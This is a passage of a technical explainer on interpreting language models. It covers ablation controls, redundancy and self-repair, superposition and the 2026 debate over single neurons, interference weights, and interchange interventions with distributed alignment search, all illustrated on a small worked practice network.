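In models with billions of parameters, researchers usually remove a selected group of units and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* for 67 grammatical phenomena, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half the pairs to find the units whose activations differed most between the two versions, then removed those units and measured the effect on the other half. A unit here is one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and 1% of the units in GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, is 768.

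| Units removed | Replacement | Fall in accuracy, selected units | Fall in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 1% | zero | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | zero | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |
| 1% | an average | 7.9 points | 5.8 points |

At 0.5% and 1%, the selected units clearly matter more than random ones. At 5%, random removal does nearly as much harm, so reporting only the 15-point fall would be misleading. The averages also combine very different results across models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

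For the mean ablation in the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave every removed unit a single mean computed over all units in all layers, rather than its own mean. In most of the models this number was almost zero, so the test nearly repeats the zero ablation and can't detect units like h3. In the practice network, the mean over all four units is 0.25. With h3 set to 0.25, the network still gets every plural sentence wrong and the loss is 0.66 nats, while setting h3 to its own mean does no damage. A random group doesn't solve this problem either, unless its units are typically as far from zero as the selected ones.

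*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a sharper contrast between selected and random neurons. Disabling 5,228 neurons selected for their connection to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the neurons in a 32-layer model, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling an equal number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, changed it 3.6% of the time. A changed category isn't always an error, since a noun and an adjective can both be good continuations, so these figures aren't comparable with a fall in accuracy.

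If removing the selected units does more harm than removing a random group, the selected units are important, but they may be important for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. They selected components on 1,000 examples and measured the damage on 200 others. For sets made up of attention heads and whole blocks of hidden units, removing a task's own set generally did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But under one of their two selection methods, removing the set for a *different* task did almost as much harm, only 0.7 points less on average. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their task. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

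Removing units that matter for some other task is therefore a stricter control than removing random ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied this control to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They removed the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and tested the model on all the others. Removing neurons selected for a language task, such as subject-verb agreement, lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on reasoning tasks. To remove a neuron in the main experiment, they replaced its activation with its value on an altered version of the problem. They report similar results when replacing the activation with its mean or with zero.

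A set of neurons can be specific to a task and still describe individual examples poorly. Li and Subramani also selected neurons separately for each example of a task. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of those selected for a single example.

### From thousands of units to a few

Subject-verb agreement seems to need fewer units than these percentages suggest. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied it in Pythia-1B, a transformer with 131,072 hidden units, using sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are". They first ranked the units with a score based on gradients, which they treat only as a source of hypotheses, and then tested the top units by replacing each activation with its mean. The measure of necessity is

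(G − G_ablated) / G

where G is the average log-odds of the correct verb. In the practice network, this gives 50% for h1 alone, 100% for h1 and h2 together and 0% for h3.

About an eighth of the way through training, some 21 units at the subject's position were enough to reach 50% on this measure. For the finished model, the search narrowed the candidates to 18 hidden units and one attention head. On 192 sentence pairs not used in the search, replacing these with their means lowered the log-odds from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing the same head and every hidden unit in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many units, gave 83%. On 80 examples adapted from Wikipedia text, the small set's necessity was still 73%.

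The attention head alone accounts for 67%, because most of the information about number passes through it. The 78% is therefore evidence about the whole chain, and doesn't show how much each of the 18 units contributes. To find that out for a small group, we can test every combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 512 subsets of nine neurons involved in choosing between "there is" and "there are". Removing one neuron at a time covers only nine of those subsets.

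## Why can switching off a single unit mislead?

When we remove one unit at a time, the others keep working, and the result can depend heavily on them. In the practice network, setting either h1 or h2 alone to zero raises the loss by 0.018 nats, but setting both to zero raises it by 0.69 nats, about 19 times the sum of the separate effects. The two units are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information and either one is enough to choose the right verb. Testing them separately therefore makes both look unimportant.

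### Redundancy

The effect of removing h1 depends on the state of h2.

| State of h2 | Loss with h1 | Loss without h1 | Effect of removing h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Set to zero | 0.018 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The choice of measure is part of the problem here. Each removal lowers the log-odds of the correct verb by 4, and removing both lowers them by 8, so the effects add up in log-odds. But the loss barely changes after the first removal, because it is almost flat when the model is very confident.

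Log-odds don't help if the flat part lies inside the network. Suppose a later unit computes tanh(5(h1 + h2)) and the log-odds are 8 times its activation. With both units working, a plural subject gives 8 tanh(10), or 8.000. Without h1 it gives 8 tanh(5), or 7.999, so neither measure would reveal that the network uses h1.

Switching off units in pairs finds information stored in two copies but can miss information stored in three. The names model has about 1.3 million triples of hidden units, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. It takes fewer tests to switch off a whole suspected group and then restore one unit at a time. When h1 and h2 are both set to zero, restoring h1 brings the loss from 0.69 back to 0.018.

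In trained networks, many units may each carry a little of the same information. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer with 125 million parameters in which some hidden units are unusually easy to interpret. A quarter of each hidden layer's parameters are used for pairs of gates, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. Each pair outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). In one pair in the first layer, gate A is high mainly at very frequent tokens, such as "the" and commas, and gate B separates these from content words such as "Nintendo".

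Removing this pair's output, or reversing its B gate, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then took the direction that distinguishes function words from content words and removed it from the whole layer's output, so that no unit could contribute it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a second pair, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

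Oskin gives only these ratios, so the damage in nats is unknown. If removing a random direction does 0.0001 nats of damage, removing the first shared direction does about 0.015. If removing a random direction does 0.00001, removing the shared direction does about 0.0015, which is hardly more than the upper limit for the single pair. A random direction is also a weak control because it carries on average only 1/768 of the variance in the layer's 768 output numbers. Removing any direction along which the activations vary a lot would probably do much more damage, whatever that direction represents.

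Removing all 384 pairs in the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, an average of about 0.006 per pair. The readable pair's effect was less than a fifth of that average. As with h1 and h2, removing the pairs in all 12 layers together had a larger effect (5.16 nats) than the sum of the effects of removing each layer's pairs separately (about 3.5 nats). But removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the 5.16-nat increase isn't specific to the readable units.

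Oskin concludes that in a redundant network researchers should remove directions rather than units, because removing units understates how much a property matters. This is good advice if we already have a candidate direction. Oskin took one from the readable pair. The evidence comes from one model with an unusual design and a single seed.

### Self-repair

When one of several redundant units is switched off, the others behave as they did before. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their output after an earlier one is switched off, which partly restores the original prediction. This can't happen among the four units of the practice network, because they are all in one layer and none receives another's output.

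Switching off a single unit can mislead because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. Researchers first described this in GPT-2 small, on the recipient-name task that Li and Janson also used. Some attention heads copy the recipient's name into the prediction. When researchers removed these heads, a "backup" head contributed more, and heads that normally lower the name's logit lowered it less. Others found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect.

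One possible explanation is that many transformers rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing the logits, so removing one large contribution makes the others larger. A network could also contain backup parts that become active only when another part fails, though it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce them, since nothing fails during it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for a simpler account, in which the later component already opposes the signal in the intact network. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair.

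We can build such a case by adding a later unit r to the practice network. This unit copies the activation of h1 and has an output weight of −3. We raise the output weight of h1 from 4 to 7 to keep the total the same. The table shows the contributions to y for a plural subject, with tanh(5) rounded to 1.

| Value of h1 | Direct contribution of h1 | Contribution of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 7 | −3 | 4 |
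| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (reversed) | −7 | 3 | −4 |

From the output weight, we'd expect y to fall by 7 when we remove h1, but it falls by 4 because the change in r offsets the other 3. Since r follows the same rule in every row, it isn't a backup for h1. The ablation correctly measures h1's total effect, which is 4. It misleads only if we mistake that figure for h1's direct contribution, or mistake the change in r for a reaction to damage.

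### Ablation as a dose

One removal can't distinguish a spare part from a standing opposition, because both predict that r's contribution will rise. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the intervention. They take two prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single detail. Let m be the average of a unit's activations on the two prompts, and Δ its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the original. They then set the unit to

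a(λ) = m − (λ/2) Δ

The dose λ sets the unit's activation. At λ = 1 the unit has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is midway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 it has its activation from the partner prompt, which makes this an interchange intervention.

Every fixed replacement value v also corresponds to some dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing it with 2.5 gives a dose of 0 for both statements, while replacing it with 0 gives −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. Zero ablation, which is meant to remove the signal, here pushes both statements far towards "false". The dose also differs from pair to pair, and it is largest for the pairs whose two activations are closest.

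Ahmad and colleagues measure a later component r by replacing its activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the first unit gets the same dose λ. The contribution E is the resulting fall in the model's preference for the correct answer. Their proposed law is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what r contributes when the first unit carries no signal, and γ_r is how strongly r depends on that signal. r is called a counterweight if γ_r is negative and a relay if it is positive. In the extended practice network, the replacement changes r's contribution from −3λ to 3λ, so E = −6λ, which gives own = 0 and γ = −6. A spare part would instead give a curve that was flat at first and rose only once the signal was weak enough.

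They tested the law on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct answer. They set these neurons to various levels and measured 81 directions later in the network, including single neurons and combinations computed from the weights.

Of the 81, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The R² was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, on the task with names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling of the final vector explained at most 4.5% of the response in the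 cases checked.

The slopes are also consistent with the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the first neuron adds to the model's internal state with the input weights of each later direction. The better the two matched, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. We'd expect this if the connection exists before any removal. However, the match predicts only the order of the slopes, not their sign or exact size, and it correlates about as strongly with the contribution in the intact model.

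The figure of 68 out of 81 counts slopes that differ from zero, but a response can have a slope without being a straight line. The evidence for a line comes from the doses of ½ and −½, but these lie between the fitted doses, where most smooth curves would also be close to a line. The response levels off beyond −1, so the law applies only to doses from −1 to 1. A zero ablation can fall well outside that range, as in the example with activations of 3 and 2.

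All four of the larger models did the same task, with one answer token. The directions were chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so we can't use the ratio of 52 to 16 to estimate how common counterweights are in general. For the cases studied, opposition that existed before the unit was switched off explains the data better than a backup that takes over afterwards. It's less clear whether this explains all self-repair, including the three heads in GPT-2 small that didn't follow the law.

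### Why single out units at all?

When a property is spread over many hidden units, we might prefer to remove directions, but the individual units still matter because tanh acts on each one separately. This prevents us from multiplying the hidden layer by an arbitrary invertible matrix and undoing it in the next weights. We can do that with embeddings without changing what the network computes, so their individual coordinates have no special status.

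Suppose two hidden units receive weighted sums of 2 and 0. Their activations are tanh(2) = 0.96 and 0. If we rotate the pair of sums by 45 degrees, both become 1.41. Applying tanh gives 0.89 twice, and rotating back gives 1.26 and 0 instead of 0.96 and 0. The rotated network computes something different, and no change to the next weights can correct this for every input. Tanh units allow only trivial changes that keep the network's computation the same, such as reordering the units or reversing a unit's sign along with its output weights.

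This is a reason to look at single units first, but it doesn't guarantee that each unit represents one thing. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it can use a combination of units as easily as a single one.

### Superposition

The main argument against studying units singly is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network stores more features than it has units by representing several features with the same units. A space of n units has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are roughly at right angles. If few features are present at a time, the network can still work despite the overlap.

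Two units can store three features in this way, for example along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A feature's score is the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. The table gives the scores for features 1, 2 and 3.

| Feature present | Both units working | Unit 1 set to zero | Unit 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
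| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

When both units work, the right feature always gets the highest score. If features 1 and 2 are present together, their scores fall to 0.5 each, so the scheme suits features that rarely occur together.

Switching off either unit affects more than one feature. Switching off the first erases feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter. Switching off the second leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 impossible to tell apart. Removing a feature's direction can also affect other features. The first unit lies along the direction of feature 1, so the column for that unit also shows the effect of removing that direction.

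Under superposition, we expect many units to respond to unrelated inputs. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and they built sparse autoencoders largely to separate the features mixed together in them.

### The 2026 dispute about neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on single neurons too early. Early in the year, Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and identified a small set of neurons that controls verb agreement. In October, Cammarata challenged the idea of superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had co-written some of the early studies of polysemantic neurons.

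The essay returns to InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied the classic examples, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In one well-known circuit, a car feature had seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

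The essay gives a rough estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata explains much of the remaining mixture as one use growing out of another. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

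Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make Goodfire's technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many hidden blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage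 from ablating it.

The ablation result doesn't contradict superposition. The superposition hypothesis also assumes that few features are present at a time, so most neurons could be unimportant on any one token. The estimate that nearly every pole has one main function would count against superposition, but it is less settled than the ablation result.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons write instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector, just as h1 in the practice network always adds its activation times 4 to the log-odds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic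 if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output each time.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Ablating a neuron will therefore seldom remove two unrelated contributions on the same input, which makes the result easier to interpret. But removing the "John" neuron could still affect sentences about both computer security and the Bible, so testing it on only one kind of sentence would miss some of its effects.

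In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So removing one neuron can understate the importance of what it carries, even if the neuron is easy to interpret. In practical tests, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

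inneratom-ai (2026) replied at the end of November with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which set the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. These are the results for the four families of dense models, meaning models without separate experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
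| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The *share* of neurons needed fell with size in every family, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so whether larger models look cleaner depends on whether we compare the number of neurons or their share. The number matters for someone who wants to trace a whole prediction by hand, and 286,000 neurons are far too many for that.

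According to the post, the original figure of 7.8% also leaves out the neurons in one expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire's test left untouched. Counting those neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

The growing numbers don't show that neurons are polysemantic, because a larger model may do more computation on each token. The test may also cause part of the growth. Larger models have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of the loss allows a smaller increase in nats. The loss can rise by 0.087 nats if it starts at 3, but only by 0.058 if it starts at 2. The result is also compatible with explaining agreement through about 100 neurons, since agreement is one behaviour and the test requires preserving nearly all of the model's predictions.

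The shares are the more worrying result for small models, because the smallest Gemma model needed the largest share of its neurons. Evidence from models with tens of billions of parameters may therefore overstate how selective neurons are in a model with a few million. Goodfire's test also doesn't transfer directly to the names model, whose tanh units can be close to 1 or −1 on most inputs, leaving few activations weak enough to drop.

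### Removing connections instead of units

Another option is to remove the connections through which a unit or token affects the output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no rescaling steps, so they could multiply its weight matrices to get a single number for each direct connection.

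For example, in the 2003 model of Bengio and colleagues, if token i is in the context, the shortcut W adds W_j · c_i to the logit of token j, where c_i is the embedding of token i and W_j is the row of W for token j. This dot product is a "virtual weight" from token i to token j. It isn't itself a parameter, but it has the same value in every context.

Each token in the transformer has an embedding of 256 numbers, and each logit has an output row of the same length. These two tables hold about 2.1 million numbers in total but determine 16.8 million token-to-logit connections, so training can't set every connection separately. Raising the connection from "IN" to "T", for example, also shifts the connections from "IN" to other tokens. This is superposition among weights, and the study's term for the useless or harmful connections it produces is "interference weights".

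The model also has 1,024 hidden units. The researchers expected these to be polysemantic, so they trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the hidden layer with 4,096 sparser features. They then counted the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. There are 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and four attention heads.

| Connection | Number |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
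| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting the attention | 104.9 million |

Altogether, 2.9 million parameters expand into 331 million connections. The researchers used two measures to find out which connections matter. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove the connection, so a harmful connection has a negative value.

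For a direct connection of size w from a token to a logit, the effectiveness is approximately

½ w² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the target token, and we average over all places in the text, counting zero wherever the source token is absent. With w = 1, a connection to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08 where it applies. The same connection to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00005. A large connection can therefore do almost nothing if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

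Removing the connection changes the loss at one place by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) + w if the target is the correct next token

and by the logarithm alone if it isn't. For a positive w, the logarithm is negative. A connection that only ever raises the probability of wrong tokens is therefore harmful everywhere, though perhaps only slightly.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a lower-case ending found in words like "solutions". In the whole training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only raise the loss. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. This is good evidence for interference, because it involves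 only tokens and doesn't depend on how well the transcoder imitates the hidden layer.

The largest connections are sometimes helpful. For a feature that is active on Chinese text, they lead to parts of Chinese characters. But for a feature for line breaks, the largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, and position also reached the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two effects nearly cancelled. This is the same arrangement as h3 and the −12 in the practice network. Removing either part alone would suggest that the feature depends heavily on position, although position makes little difference to it overall.

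In a sample of 1,111 connections of all kinds, nearly all of the most effective ones were helpful. Within each kind, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The moderately effective connections included both helpful and harmful ones, which a researcher can't tell apart without measuring the loss.

The researchers then removed connections together, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

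| Connections removed | Connections left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most connections are therefore dispensable. This conclusion is safer than one based on adding up separate removals, because removing the connections together would expose any redundancy among them. But after the 70% cut, 99 million connections remain, 34 times as many as the model has parameters. Removing 99% left about as many connections as the original model had parameters, and it badly damaged performance.

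A better way of choosing connections might not help much, because nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 had positive average helpfulness. But helpfulness was very unevenly distributed, and about 2.4% of all connections would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness. That estimate comes from removing connections separately, so it has the same weakness as the ablations of h1 and h2. The researchers also expect that the effects of removing many connections won't add up exactly.

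### Splitting the weights into components

The study in Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that the model might look simpler if described in terms other than tokens and transcoder features. Parameter decomposition tries to find such terms in the network's weights. It writes the weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that only a few are needed on any one input. A component can extend across many hidden units. One version learns components of the simplest kind, a column of numbers times a row, and estimates the importance of each by removing random amounts of it.

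The practice network shows what we might gain. The weights that read the subject's embedding (s, 3g) form a table with one row per hidden unit:

| Unit | Weight on s | Weight on 3g |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 5 | 0 |
| h2 | 5 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | 1 | 0 |

The whole table is the column (5, 5, 0, 1) times the row (1, 0), so it is a single component. Removing it sets h1, h2 and h4 to zero at once and raises the loss by 0.69 nats, and we don't have to guess which units belong together. It does not change h3, because h3's activation comes from an offset and not from the subject.

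In 2026 researchers used a method of this kind to decompose the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters, which is at the upper end of what counts as small. The method doesn't remove interference, because the components still pass information through the same narrow internal vectors. Multiplying successive components together can again produce large connections that the model never uses.

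## Can an intervention show what a representation stands for?

Ablation shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. For example, setting h1 and h2 to 0 leaves the practice network with almost no preference between the verbs. We'd expect the same result whether the two units represented the subject's number or anything else the network needed to choose a verb. To find out what they represent, we need an experiment in which each possibility predicts a different output.

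An interchange intervention can test what a component stands for. It copies the component's activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. If the component stands for a property, the network should then behave as if the base had the source's value of that property.

When the base sentence is "the dogs near the fence", copying both h1 and h2 from a sentence with a singular subject moves y from about 8 to about −8, while copying only one of them moves it to about 0. The source sentence we choose determines which explanations we can tell apart.

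| Subject of the source | y after copying h1 and h2 | Prediction if they stand for number | Prediction if they stand for living or non-living |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −8.1 | singular verb | no change |
| "fences" | 7.9 | no change | some change |
| "fence" | −8.1 | singular verb | some change |

The first two sources rule out "living or non-living", but the third doesn't. Even with well-chosen sources, some rival interpretations remain. The two units could stand for the number of the subject or the number of the upcoming verb, which agree in every sentence of this task. We could tell these apart only in a model that also handles sentences like "the dogs barked", where the verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects.

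### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes the phrase "behave as if" precise. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison with three parts.

1. A simple algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. For the practice network, it could be "set N to the subject's number, then choose the verb with number N".
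2. A mapping from each variable to some of the network's activations. Here N could correspond to h1 and h2, with "plural" meaning that their sum is positive.
3. A test. We give N its value from a source sentence in the algorithm, copy the corresponding activations in the network, and compare the two outputs.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this mapping if interventions on the two always have matching effects. Since trained networks rarely match perfectly, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. These are the practice network's scores for different choices of units.

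| Units that correspond to N | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 100% |
| h1 | 75% |
| h3 | 50% |
| h4 | 50% |

In half of the sources, the subject has the same number as in the base, so the algorithm predicts no change. Copying a unit that does nothing therefore scores 50%. Copying h1 alone also gives the predicted result in half of the remaining cases, because y is then close to 0 and the verb agrees with the nearer noun.

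### Learning which directions to swap

A variable need not correspond to whole units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units without a nonlinear function:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The obvious algorithm stores x1 and x2 in separate variables and then combines them. Suppose we match the first variable to h1, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. After the intervention, the algorithm has two ones and outputs "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false".

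This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs, and a small random test could easily miss it. It occurs because the hidden layer is a copy of the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, all 16 pairs match.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples.

1. Freeze the network. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many directions each variable gets.
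2. Start with a random rotation of the layer.
3. For a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the run continue.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that they agree more often.
5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

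h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In the practice network, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) swaps h1 and h2 together. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many directions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For an algorithm that first checks each pair separately, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, while the best result from a search over groups of whole units was 60%. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS scored about 50%. These figures are the best of three runs on the pairs of inputs used to train the rotation, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on new pairs.

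Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that behaved, with 100% accuracy, like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a further search split those directions into parts that stood for the identity of each word, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation. The same kind of split failed in the network that compares pairs of objects, with about 51% accuracy, which suggests that this network does store whether the objects match.

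### A direction that works by another route

DAS looks for any direction that has the desired effect, but the network may never use that direction itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen, and the practice network contains an example.

Consider v = (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which combines h3 and h4. Swapping either unit alone has no effect, since h3 never varies and h4 has an output weight of zero. Now swap along v from a singular sentence into a plural one:

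- v · h_source − v · h_base = 0.71 × (−0.76 − 0.76) = −1.08
- h3 changes by 0.71 × (−1.08) = −0.76, from 1.00 to 0.24
- y changes by 12 × (−0.76) = −9.1, from about 8 to about −1.1

The verb becomes singular. In the other direction, y goes from about −8 to about 1.1. The swap therefore scores 100% on the sentence pairs, although the network never carries the subject's number along this route. The swap reads the number from h4, which Makelov and colleagues would call disconnected, and writes it into h3, which they would call dormant.

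They found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of supplying the recipient's name. They ran DAS on one block of hidden units that, according to earlier work, contributes little to this task, and on the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed and how often the model switched to the other name. Removing 100% would leave no preference on average.

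| What they swapped | Preference removed | Name switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden block | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

Swapping one direction in the hidden block had a far larger effect than swapping the whole block, which is hard to explain if the block normally carries this information. Removing the direction's disconnected part also removed most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. The block has many disconnected directions because its 3,072 units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output.

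Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a method that switches the name 4% of the time has failed to find anything. Measuring the preference can exaggerate small effects, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing any answer. They also object that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and never tested it on others.

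These are good reasons to demand high accuracy on new examples, but doing so doesn't remove the problem, because the direction through h3 and h4 has perfect accuracy on every sentence. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often contribute to the same task. If three components each removed half of the preference, together they would change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. They use a three-unit example from Makelov and colleagues, with activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The third unit clearly carries the signal, but in their calculation its direction keeps only 20% of its effect. This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the swap formula assumes, it keeps the whole effect. But the misleading direction through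 the first two units also passes the rescaled test. In a network with a single output, all directions that affect the output become the same once the disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled, so this test can't tell them apart. In the practice network, the h3 values after the swap are a better clue. They are 0.24, which never occurs in a normal run, and 1.76, which tanh can't produce.

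### Mappings without limits

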